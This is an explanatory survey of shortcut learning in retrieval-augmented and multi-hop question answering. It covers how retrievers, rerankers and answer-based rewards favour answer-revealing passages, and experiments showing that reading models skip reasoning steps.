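# Shortcut learning in retrieval-augmented question answering: when retrieved passages give the answer away

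## What is retrieval-augmented question answering, and when is an answer in a passage a shortcut?

In retrieval-augmented question answering, a system fetches passages from a large collection of text and gives them, with the question, to a language model that writes the answer. The method's usual abbreviation, RAG, comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A language model already stores many facts in its parameters, the numbers fixed in training, but its makers cannot easily revise those facts or trace an answer back to them. Retrieval adds a source of facts that they can revise and inspect.

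Researchers also use such systems to train and test reasoning, with questions that should require a model to combine facts from several passages. If one retrieved passage happens to state the answer, the model can copy it, and a correct answer is then weak evidence of reasoning. A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without some of the steps that the task's designers meant to train or test. In shortcut learning, a model comes to rely on such shortcuts.

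### From question to answer

The retriever first searches the collection and returns the passages that best match the question. BM25, an older method still in wide use, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrievers use a neural network to turn the question and each passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and rank the passages by the inner product of the two vectors. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and searched them with a dense retriever. Dense retrievers can compute the passage vectors in advance, which makes the search fast, but they never compare the question and the passage word by word.

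A reranker is a second model that reorders a short list of retrieved passages, or selects some of them, before the language model receives them. A common type is the cross-encoder, which processes the question and one passage together. This is slower but more precise than processing them separately. Some systems have no reranker. The one built by Lewis and colleagues scored 44.5% on the Natural Questions benchmark, compared with 41.5% for an earlier system that had one.

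The last component is the reader, also called the generator, which produces the answer from the question and the passages. Early readers were extractive, meaning that they could only copy a stretch of text from a passage, so they always failed when no passage contained the answer. A reader that writes freely can still answer correctly in those cases. The model of Lewis and colleagues did so for 11.8% of such questions in the Natural Questions dataset, using either clues in the passages or its own parameters. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model took it from a passage.

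In newer systems the three stages can repeat. A search agent is a language model that issues several queries in turn and decides when to answer. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one that writes its reasoning and then a query between two markers. The system runs the query and inserts the results into the text, and the model continues until it writes a final answer or reaches an action limit.

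### Hops, distractors and the benchmarks

A single-hop question needs one fact from one passage. A multi-hop question should require facts from two or more passages, and each step between facts is called a hop. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. The first hop leads from the band to Thom Yorke, and the second leads from him to his date of birth. Yorke is the bridge entity, which links the two hops and is not named in the question. Some multi-hop questions have no bridge entity. For example, a comparison question might ask whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams, which names both men.

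Supporting passages are those that together justify the answer in the intended way. Benchmark designers usually mix them with distractors, which are passages that look relevant but do not help answer the question.

Five benchmarks recur in the research on shortcuts. Natural Questions is mainly single-hop, according to *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Its annotators marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, on a Wikipedia page, along with a short answer.

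HotpotQA contains 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote after seeing two Wikipedia paragraphs. In its distractor setting, the model receives those two paragraphs and eight distractors. In its full wiki setting, the system has to find the evidence among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues judged that about 6% of a sample of 100 questions needed only one of the two paragraphs, but later experiments called this estimate into question.

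*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of 192,606 questions generated from templates using Wikipedia and the structured database Wikidata. One template yields a question about Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather, which requires finding Lincoln's mother and then her father. Every question comes with ten paragraphs and the chain of facts that leads to its answer.

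*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) combines existing single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" leads from Belfast, where he died, to Northern Ireland and then to its currency, the pound sterling. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, according to *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on multi-hop inference. More than half of the answerable validation questions have only two hops.

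BrowseComp instead tests search agents on the open web. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The original benchmark doesn't include supporting pages. Chen and colleagues added them for 830 of the questions and built a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents so that different agents search the same material.

### Scoring an answer and rewarding it

The gold answer is the one that a dataset counts as correct. Two scores compare a model's answer with it, and *SQuAD* (2016), an influential reading-comprehension dataset, defines both so that punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" do not count. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. F1 measures the overlap of words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that are in the gold answer, with recall, the share of the gold answer's words that the model produced:

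F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the gold answer is "Ada Merrick" and the model writes "the architect Ada Merrick". Exact match is 0. F1 ignores the article "the", which leaves three words, two of them correct, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. If the model writes "Paul Merrick", a different person, precision and recall are both 1/2 and F1 is 0.5. When a dataset lists several gold answers, the best match counts. Neither score depends on how the model arrived at its answer.

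The same is true of much of the training. In reinforcement learning from answer correctness, a model makes several attempts at a question, called rollouts, and a rule assigns each one a reward. Jin and colleagues used exact match of the final answer as the only reward. DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also based its accuracy reward on the final result. It deliberately put no constraint on the content of the reasoning because it thought human patterns of reasoning might limit the model.

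Both used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the attempts at one question with each other. (Jin and colleagues tried a second algorithm as well.) Each attempt receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question, the number used in *DeepSeek-R1*, and four are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, within limits on how far one update may change the model. If two of the correct attempts worked through both hops and two copied the answer from a passage, all four get the same advantage.

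When all 16 attempts are correct, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail. A passage that makes a question trivially easy can therefore reinforce copying only while some attempts still fail.

### One question, four contexts

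An invented question shows how much the passages given to the reader model matter: in which town was the architect of the Tolvane Lighthouse born? The architect, Ada Merrick, is the bridge entity, and her birthplace, Eskerby, is the gold answer. The lighthouse, architect and town are all fictional, so the model cannot know the answer before reading the passages.

| Context | Text that the reader receives |
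|---|---|
| Both supporting passages, with a distractor | "Ada Merrick designed the Tolvane Lighthouse." "Ada Merrick was born in Eskerby." "The architect Paul Renn was born in Port Lorne." |
| One passage with the whole answer | "The architect of the Tolvane Lighthouse, a native of Eskerby, refused her fee." |
| The last-hop passage alone | "Ada Merrick, an architect, was born in Eskerby." |
| The answer string without support | "The ferry between Port Lorne and Eskerby runs twice a day." |

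Given both supporting passages and the distractor about Renn, the reader has to establish that Merrick was the architect to choose her birthplace over his. Only the distractor prevents a shortcut here. Without it, Eskerby is the only town in the text, so the reader can name it without using the sentence about the lighthouse, even though the text still contains all the evidence.

The passage with the whole answer permits a shortcut. A reader can match the words of the question to a single sentence and copy the town without finding out who the architect was. Such a passage is answer-revealing, meaning that the answer can be read from it without any other passage. The passage also fully justifies the answer, so it is awkward to call this case a failure.

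The last-hop passage alone permits a worse kind of shortcut. The question asks for a town and the passage mentions only one, so a model can answer correctly just by matching the answer type, even though nothing in the text connects Merrick with the lighthouse. Trivedi and colleagues found a real case in HotpotQA, a question about the famous satirical novel by the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The writer is Kurt Vonnegut, but a model can find the novel without identifying him, because the context mentions only one person best known for a satirical novel. This is disconnected reasoning, in which a model reaches the answer from separate facts without connecting them.

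Trivedi and colleagues also give a simple argument for why such a route can work better than completing every hop. Suppose a model performs each hop correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Its probability of completing all k hops is at most p^k, which shrinks as k grows. If it can perform the last hop without the earlier ones with probability r, its chance of success stays at r however many hops there are. With p = 0.9, the full route succeeds 81% of the time for two hops and 66% for four. A last-hop guess that works 70% of the time is therefore worse for the two-hop question but better for the four-hop one. Adding hops does not remove the shortcut unless the question designers also reduce r.

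The ferry sentence offers no such route because it mentions two towns without linking either to an architect. A reader that writes "Eskerby" has therefore guessed. The passage is still answer-bearing, meaning that a program searching for the gold answer would find the string there, so a count of answer-bearing passages will overstate how often the answer was really available. A string search can also miss an answer that a passage does provide. Chen and colleagues describe a question whose answer is the number of an author's publications, 7. The author's web page lists all seven but may never contain the figure. For this reason, Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide by meaning which documents contain the answer.

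### Looking something up and taking a shortcut

The sentence about the native of Eskerby is useful to somebody who wants to know where the architect of the lighthouse was born. It is short and answers the question, so a system that ranked it first would be working correctly. Making the system work through two passages instead would require more processing and add a chance of error.

The same sentence is a shortcut when the aim is to test whether a model can connect two facts, or to train it to do so. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, define shortcuts as correlations in the data that let a model perform well without acquiring all the knowledge its designers intended. Whether a passage is a shortcut therefore depends on what the designers intended the model to learn, and no retriever could detect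 that from the text alone.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of the problem often combine several claims. For example, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking the Reranker* that standard rerankers often surface "answer-revealing passages that encourage shortcut learning". Part of this statement is about ranking, and the rest makes three claims about how the passages affect the model. Each of the three can be true even if the next is false.

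The weakest claim is that a model depends on the answer's presence. Experimenters test this by removing the passage that contains the answer, or masking the answer, and measuring how far the score falls. A large fall shows dependence, but a model that reasons well would also fail without the fact it needed. Designers of retrieval systems want models to depend on evidence in this way.

A stronger claim is that the model omitted the intended steps. To test this, the experimenter has to leave the answer in place and disrupt the steps that lead to it, for instance by removing the passage that identifies the architect. A model that still answers "Eskerby" did not need that passage. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (2020) uses another test, which splits HotpotQA questions in two and asks the model each part separately. A model that answers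 the whole question correctly but gets a part wrong probably reached the answer some other way, though it may only have misunderstood the wording of the part. Some experimenters instead train a separate model on incomplete input, such as single paragraphs. Its success proves that the dataset permits a shortcut, but not that a model with the full input takes it.

It is even harder to show that training taught the model to skip steps, because the model may have copied answers from passages before the training began. Showing this requires training two copies of the model on the same questions in the same way, one with passages that reveal the answer and one without such passages. Both copies must then be tested on contexts where copying fails, such as the lighthouse question with Renn's birthplace among the passages. If the copy trained on answer-revealing passages names the wrong town more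 often because it skips the link to Merrick, and not because it handles unfamiliar text poorly, then the training caused it to skip steps.

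## Do retrievers and rerankers favour passages that state the answer?

A retriever does not have the gold answer when it searches. If it still scores passages that state the answer higher, either it learned to do so in training or those passages share some other feature that raises their scores, such as brevity or words from the question. There is evidence for both explanations.

### Answer strings as training labels

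The standard recipe for training a dense retriever goes back to Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. Each training question q came with one positive passage p⁺ and several negative passages p⁻. If s(q, p) is the retriever's score for a passage, the training minimised

loss = −log [ exp s(q, p⁺) / (exp s(q, p⁺) + Σ exp s(q, p⁻)) ]

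The loss is small when the positive passage scores far above the negatives, so what the retriever learns depends on how its designers choose the positives and negatives. Three of the five datasets supplied only questions and answers, so Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer as the positive, and dropped the question if none of the top 100 did. For Natural Questions and SQuAD, they used the passages that came with the datasets, but these improved results only slightly over using any passage that contained the answer.

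The negatives were mostly the positive passages of other questions. The best model was also trained with one harder negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer. This passage and the positive both resemble the question, and the only difference guaranteed by how they were chosen is that the positive contains the answer.

This would mislabel a bridge passage, which identifies the bridge entity. For the question of where the Tolvane Lighthouse's architect was born, the sentence "Ada Merrick designed the Tolvane Lighthouse" shares words with the question but does not contain the answer, "Eskerby". The recipe could therefore select it as a negative, even though the intended reasoning starts with that sentence. The problem matters less for single-hop questions, which have no bridge passage.

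Researchers use the same answer string to judge whether retrieval has succeeded. Karpukhin and colleagues counted the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contained the answer. With k = 20 on Natural Questions, their retriever reached 78.4% and BM25 59.1%. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) states this convention explicitly, defining a passage as relevant if it contains the answer's sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. By this measure, a retriever could get a perfect score on a multi-hop benchmark without ever finding a bridge passage.

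### Reranking by an expected answer

A reranker can use the answer more directly if a language model first guesses it. Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues (2025), in *ASRank*, had a large model write a short text about what the answer should look like, which they call the answer scent. A smaller model then generates an answer a from each retrieved passage d, and the passage's score combines three terms:

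score(d) = log p(a | d, q, S) + log p(d | q) − log p(a | q)

Here q is the question and S is the scent. The first term is high when the passage and the scent together make the answer probable. The second reflects the relevance the first search assigned to the passage, and the third corrects for answers that are likely given the question alone.

On Natural Questions, reranking BM25's results in this way raised top-1 accuracy from 22.1% to 47.3%. When Abdallah and colleagues replaced the scent with a meaningless placeholder, accuracy was 23.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from the scent. Some of the gain probably came from text around the guessed answer. Few answers to such questions need even 50 tokens, but with a different retriever, cutting the scent from 128 tokens to 50 lowered top-1 accuracy from 51.3% to 42.6%.

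The method did less well on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two passages. It raised a dense retriever's top-2 score from 18.5 to 42.6, but MDR, a retriever built for multi-hop questions, scored 65.9. (*ASRank* states in its text that the method surpasses MDR, but its table contradicts this.) MDR had about 90,000 training examples and ASRank had none, so the gap can't be attributed to the expected answer alone. For the top 20 passages, the gap was only one point (79.2 against 80.2). This would be consistent with the method finding one of the two passages easily and ranking the other too low, but Abdallah and colleagues do not report the two separately.

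### How search agents inherit the answer label

Two training methods from late 2026 use the gold answer in the rewards for search agents. In *SEEDS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that sees the title and a short excerpt of each retrieved document and chooses which to open. To judge its choices, they counted a document as useful if it contained the gold answer. They acknowledge that this test misses bridge passages and accepts documents that mention the answer in an unrelated context.

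Liu and colleagues also trained a version of the agent, first by having it imitate demonstrations from a larger model. They kept a demonstration if its final answer was correct or if the gold answer appeared anywhere in the text that the larger model had seen, and then replaced the final answer with the gold one. Some demonstrations may therefore end in a correct answer that the larger model never reached.

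Reinforcement learning followed. A correct final answer earned 1, and the agent received a smaller bonus for its choice of documents:

- +0.15 for each positive document that it opened for the first time
- −0.05 for each negative document that it opened
- −0.15 for each positive document that it saw in an excerpt but left unopened, if its final answer was wrong

The total bonus was limited to between -0.6 and 0.6. For Natural Questions, a document was positive if it contained the answer. For HotpotQA, a document was positive if its title was among the annotated supporting articles, so bridge documents also counted. Other HotpotQA documents that contained the answer were neutral and added nothing to the bonus.

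As the agent trained with these rewards, it opened a larger share of the visible positive documents. The share rose from 32% early in training to 74% by the end for Natural Questions, and from 42% to 88% for HotpotQA. The reward for correct answers could have caused part of this increase. Still, the HotpotQA result shows that an agent can learn to open bridge documents when its designers label them as useful.

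The other method needs no document labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, measure how probable a set of documents D makes the reference answer:

Φ(D) = (1/L) Σ log π(yₗ | x, D, y₁ … yₗ₋₁), summed over l = 1 to L

Here x is the question, y is the reference answer, L is the number of tokens in y, and π is a frozen copy of the model in training. The copy receives only the question and the documents, not the agent's reasoning or queries, so the agent cannot raise the value by hinting at an answer in its reasoning. Dividing by L keeps long answers from scoring lower just because of their length. Two earlier methods, IGPO and TIPS, also reward changes in the likelihood of the answer, but they compute that likelihood from the whole dialogue.

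If Dₖ is everything the agent has retrieved after its k-th search, the better-performing of two variants gives that search the return

Uₖ = [Φ(D_H) − Φ(Dₖ₋₁)] / (cH)

where H = 3 is the maximum number of searches and c = 2 is a scaling constant. The return covers all the progress from search k onwards. Wang and colleagues then compare returns across attempts at the same question, withhold positive credit from searches that find nothing new, and add a small correction to the ordinary advantage, 0.2 at most.

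### What happens to the bridge passage

The lighthouse question shows how differently these rules treat the same text. Its main words are "town", "architect", "Tolvane", "Lighthouse" and "born". For each passage, the table gives the number of these words it contains and the bonus an agent would earn for opening it under each of the two rules in *SEEDS*. The bonuses are for the case where every passage comes from a different article and only the first two articles count as supporting.

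| Passage | Question words shared | Natural Questions rule | HotpotQA rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ada Merrick designed the Tolvane Lighthouse." | 2 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| "Ada Merrick was born in Eskerby." | 1 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| "The architect of the Tolvane Lighthouse, a native of Eskerby, refused her fee." | 3 | +0.15 | 0 |
| "The ferry between Port Lorne and Eskerby runs twice a day." | 0 | +0.15 | 0 |
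| "The architect Paul Renn was born in Port Lorne." | 2 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The bridge passage, in the first row, does poorly under the answer-string rule because it lacks the answer. The last-hop passage contains the answer but shares few words with the question, since it mentions Merrick and the question does not. Even the distractor about Renn shares more. Only the answer-revealing passage does well on both measures.

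Longer chains can include a passage that contains neither the answer nor any important word from the question. For example, one step in answering the MuSiQue question about the currency used where Billy Giles died is that Belfast is in Northern Ireland. A retriever that has only the original question is unlikely to give a high rank to a sentence stating this fact. A search agent can get around this by issuing a new query about Belfast, if it has learned to follow up such clues.

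The likelihood reward handles a bridge passage better than a string label does, but only if the agent completes the chain. Suppose Φ is −6 before any search, stays at −6 after the agent finds that Merrick was the architect, rises to −1 after it finds her birthplace, and does not change in the third search. The first and second searches then each have a return of (−1 + 6) / 6, or 5/6. If the later searches had failed, the first would have had a return of 0 even though it found the right passage. If the first search had instead found the answer-revealing passage, its return would again have been 5/6, so this reward does not favour the two-step route over the answer-revealing passage. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that a bridge passage may not immediately make the answer more probable.

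In practice their reward did not stop agents from following bridges. One MuSiQue question asks for the location of the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV. An agent trained only on final answers found that the code belongs to Cabo Verde, repeated its query twice and answered "Cabo Verde". The agent trained with the likelihood reward searched for Cabo Verde's location and correctly answered "central Atlantic Ocean". The authors picked this example, and the overall MuSiQue scores are mixed. Exact match fell from 14.3% to 13.4% with a 3-billion-parameter model and rose from 13.5% to 16.9% with a 7-billion-parameter model.

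Another approach rewards the agent for how much of the required evidence it finds. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, object that a later version of Search-R1 rewards retrieval of the answer document, so the agent can earn the reward by finding a single document. They instead reward the fraction of the supporting documents retrieved. For the lighthouse question, this would be 0.5 after either supporting passage and 1 after both. In a test with a small model, adding this reward to the one for correct answers raised average exact match on six multi-hop benchmarks from 16.5% to 20.0%.

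Their results also show that counting single hits can obscure how rarely a system finds every document a question needs. On MuSiQue, their full system retrieved 25.9% of all the supporting documents but found the complete set for only 8.2% of questions.

### When surface features outweigh the answer

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested whether the presence of an answer affects how dense retrievers score a document. For 250 questions, they built pairs of documents that differed in one feature at a time. In the simplest test, both documents opened with a sentence that named the subject of the question, but only one of these sentences gave the answer. Two retrievers trained on labelled data, Dragon+ and Dragon-RoBERTa, scored the document with the answer higher on average. Contriever, which was trained without relevance labels, scored it lower.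 This is consistent with the preference coming from labels, though the models also differ in other ways.

In other tests, both documents contained the answer. The retrievers scored documents higher when they began with the answer sentence, left out the surrounding text, repeated the subject's name, or spelled it as the question did.

Fayyaz and colleagues then tested whether these features could outweigh the answer itself. They paired two documents for each question. One repeated the subject's name and said something else about it, without the answer. The other contained the answer sentence, with four unrelated sentences before it and the same four after it. For a question about the publisher of *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the unrelated sentences described a town in Nigeria. The eight retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs (1.2% for Dragon+). Few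 real documents bury an answer like this, so these percentages do not measure how often retrievers fail in ordinary use. But they show that a retriever can favour the answer in a fair comparison and still rank it below a page that merely repeats a name.

Rerankers might be expected to do better. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, compared six of them with BM25. Their measure was the share of cases in which the top passage was a correct one:

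| Dataset | BM25 | Six rerankers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.46 | 0.56 to 0.85 |
| LitQA2 (scientific papers) | 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.78 |
| DRUID (fact-checking with web pages) | 0.66 | 0.65 to 0.73 |

All six rerankers beat BM25 word matching on Natural Questions, some by a wide margin, but they barely did so on DRUID, where their top choices agreed more often with BM25's ranking than with the correct labels. The rerankers tended to fail when the correct passage resembled the question much less than some wrong passage did. However, DRUID contains claims to check rather than questions with short answers, and a prompt adapted to fact-checking raised GPT-4o's score from 0.73 to 0.83, so part of the weakness came from the instructions.

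Training can also make a reranker rely on matching words. Mao, Plank and Litschko (2025), in *Relevant for the Right Reasons?*, wrote 200 test cases with the help of GPT-5 in which only the irrelevant passage shared keywords with the query. Llama-3.1-8B made no mistakes on them before training as a reranker. After training on English relevance data, it chose the irrelevant passage 62 times, and rewriting that passage to remove the shared words corrected half of these errors. The same training raised its score on a standard English ranking benchmark from 51.1 to 72.4. Relevant passages in ordinary data usually share words with the query, so a reranker can gain accuracy by relying on those shared words.

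The general claim is therefore only partly true. Labels and rewards based on the answer string push retrieval towards passages that contain the answer, but a short or word-matching passage without the answer can still rank higher. Sun and colleagues' narrower claim, that standard rerankers often surface answer-revealing passages, is plausible partly because a sentence that answers a multi-hop question by itself usually has to repeat part of the question, as the one about the native of Eskerby does. Word matching alone could therefore bring it to the top. None of these experiments compared such a sentence with the supporting passages for the same question, so they can't separate the effect of containing the answer from the effect of matching the question's words.

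## How was it shown that reading-comprehension models skip steps?

Most of the early evidence comes from HotpotQA's distractor setting, where the model always receives both supporting paragraphs along with eight distractors. Retrieval cannot fail there, so any skipped step is due to the model. The first experiments removed evidence from the model's input. Others kept the evidence and either added misleading text or asked about each step separately.

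### Readers that cannot combine paragraphs

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained a model to find the sentence that contains the answer, but had it score each sentence separately so that it could not connect facts from different sentences. It still picked a sentence with the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. One question asks for the city where a hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of has its head office. A reader is meant to identify the company as the Oberoi Group, then find that its head office is in Delhi. But the text describes the Oberoi Group as "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", so a model can use the word-overlap shortcut, matching this description to the question without using the sentence about the family. The 57.2% may overstate how many questions the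 model could answer, because some sentences contain several plausible answers.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a reader that had to produce the answer itself. It used BERT, a pretrained language model, to process the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, it gave an answer and scored how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. This reader reached 67.08 F1 on the validation questions. The best model in their comparison, which could combine paragraphs, scored 69.76 on the test questions.

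People could also answer many of the questions without one of the supporting paragraphs. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions but withheld the supporting paragraph that did not contain the answer. These students scored 82.06 F1, while a different group given all ten paragraphs scored 87.37.

### Entity types and redundant facts

To find out why one paragraph was so often enough, Min and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions together with their paragraphs.

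| What they found | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The question needs both paragraphs | 27% |
| The distractors are too weak to rule out a shortcut | 35% |
| Part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| The question has only one step | 8% |
| The annotated answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

Weak distractors mostly allow an entity-type shortcut, in which a model picks the only entity of the right type. For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. One paragraph says that this nature reserve protects bonobos, and another gives their former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. Since only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, a model can answer from that paragraph and ignore the reserve.

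The single-paragraph reader did fairly well even when the question revealed little more than the type of answer. Min and colleagues cut each question to five words starting from the question word, which would leave "What is the former name" in the bonobo example. The reader's F1 score fell only from 67.08 to 52.13. Chen and Durrett found something similar when they turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. A model that received the question and options but no passages chose correctly 68.0% of the time, while a model that had the passages scored 70.0% on a similar test. Most of the wrong options were probably easy to exclude, since Chen and Durrett picked them at random from the entities in the documents.

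Redundant facts in a question are a different problem. Another question asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company has only one founder, so a reader can find the answer without the description. A distractor about another animal would block the shortcut in the bonobo question, but no truthful distractor could make that description necessary in the Kaiser question.

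The 8% of questions with only one step is close to the 6% that HotpotQA's creators estimated. Most of the other shortcuts can be found only by reading the question alongside its distractors or checking whether every condition in the question is needed.

Comparison questions were mostly hard to answer from a single paragraph. On those that clearly need both paragraphs, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, the single-paragraph reader scored 54.46 F1, close to chance with two options. Comparison questions make up about a fifth of the HotpotQA validation set, so the finding mainly concerns bridge questions.

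How often questions contain a word-overlap shortcut depends on the dataset and on how the shortcut is defined. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) took the five words on each side of the answer and removed common words such as "the". They counted a shortcut if at least two of the remaining words, and at least 65% of them, also appeared in the question. By this rule, 151 of 715 bridge questions (21%) in a subset of HotpotQA had the shortcut, compared with 56 of 5,791 (1%) in 2WikiMultiHopQA. They wrote that they did not count entity-type shortcuts because no existing dataset prevented them.

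Ho and colleagues tested their new dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, with a single-paragraph reader. The reader scored 8.7 F1 points lower on it than on HotpotQA, which they took as evidence that many of their questions need several hops. But a reader that could combine paragraphs also got lower answer scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so part of the drop may be because its questions are harder in general.

### Harder distractors and a gap in the argument

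Min and colleagues tested whether replacing weak distractors with stronger ones would reduce the problem. For each question, they took 50 Wikipedia paragraphs that resembled it and chose the eight that their reader scored as most likely to contain the answer. The reader's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, but recovered to 60.10 after they retrained it with distractors chosen in the same way. Because the reader still processed one paragraph at a time, it must have learned to use other cues within single paragraphs. The result was similar when they chose only paragraphs about the same type of entity as the supporting paragraphs. F1 fell to 40.73 and recovered to 58.42 after retraining.

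More paragraphs did not remove the shortcuts either. The reader scored 53.12 F1 when the two supporting paragraphs were mixed with 500 retrieved ones.

Like any test on incomplete input, these results show that the dataset permits shortcuts, but not that an ordinary model takes them. Ho and colleagues' survey of shortcuts concludes from such results that the models do not perform multi-hop reasoning. This is true by design for a model that processes one paragraph at a time. But a model that receives both supporting paragraphs may use both, even if one would have been enough. To show that it skipped a step, an experimenter has to test that model rather than a more limited one, preferably with all the evidence in place.

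### Planting a false answer

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, showed that models skip steps by keeping both supporting documents and adding others that defeat word matching. They had found a word-overlap shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One question asks for the headquarters city of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. One document names his employer, Tata Consultancy Services, and the other places the company's headquarters in Mumbai. None of the original distractor documents mentions a headquarters, so a reader can find the answer just by looking for the word "headquarters".

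Their program creates a misleading document in four steps:

1. It copies the document that contains the answer.
2. It replaces the answer with a related word, in this case Delhi. The program picks from the ten nearest words in a standard set of word vectors and rejects any that are spelled too much like the answer.
3. It replaces the name of the company with the title of a random Wikipedia article, in this case Valencia Street Circuit. Otherwise the copy would place Tata Consultancy Services in Delhi and contradict the correct answer.
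4. It adds another document that contains the title Valencia Street Circuit. Without this step, a model could learn to recognise the false documents because their titles appear nowhere else.

The resulting document describes Valencia Street Circuit Limited, an Indian technology company based in Delhi. It matches the question's words as well as the original does, but nothing connects it with Warrier. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples and found none in which a false document contradicted the correct answer.

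The researchers tested four readers, giving them four misleading documents for each document that contained the answer. In the table, "supporting labels" means the reader also learned to mark the supporting sentences. The two-step reader can focus on a different part of the question at each hop, and it learned to identify the bridge entity after the first hop. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct answer.

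| Reader | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, adversarial test | Adversarial training, ordinary test | Adversarial training, adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Baseline with supporting labels | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-step | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step with supporting labels | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

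After ordinary training, the baseline lost 15.7 points, or 37% of its score. When a baseline reader went from a correct answer to a wrong one, the new answer included text from a misleading document in 96.3% of cases. This is good evidence that the link to Warrier's employer had not determined the original answer in those cases. But a reader that only matched words would have lost more, about four-fifths of its correct answers to bridge questions, because it would have had five nearly identical documents to choose from. The baseline therefore seems to have used the link some of the time, or responded to other signs that the documents were false.

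For adversarial training, Jiang and Bansal added 40% of the altered examples to the normal training set. The baseline regained 11 of the 15.7 points it had lost on the adversarial test, and its score on the ordinary test fell by less than one point. With supporting labels, both readers did about as well on the adversarial test as on the ordinary one.

It is hard to tell how much of this recovery comes from better reasoning. Min and colleagues' reader also recovered after retraining, although it could not combine paragraphs at all. Jiang and Bansal's misleading documents are a harder test because they are nearly identical to the real one except for the link and the answer. But when the number of misleading documents rose from four to eight, the adversarially trained baseline's score fell again, from 37.65 to 34.14.

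Adding misleading documents cannot make a question require several steps if one passage answers it completely. Jiang and Bansal give the example of a question about who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. One document states that *The Babadook* was her debut and also names its producers.

### Asking for the steps one by one

Researchers can also test a reader with all its evidence in place by asking it for the intermediate answers. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, Tang, Ng and Tung used a program to split HotpotQA bridge questions into two sub-questions, and human annotators checked and corrected 1,000 of the results. One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. A reader correctly answered 1999. But it named *True Lies* instead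 of *End of Days* when asked which film this was, and again answered 1999 when asked for the year of the promo for *End of Days*.

All three readers often failed in this way. The table shows how many whole questions each reader answered correctly, and the share of these where it got at least one part wrong. The lenient score also accepts answers that mostly overlap with the correct one, such as "City of Angels" without the word "film".

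| Reader | Whole question correct (exact match) | Of these, at least one part wrong | The same share with lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 58.1% | 60.4% | 48.9% |
| DecompRC | 63.1% | 50.4% | 38.4% |
| CogQA | 53.2% | 49.8% | 38.9% |

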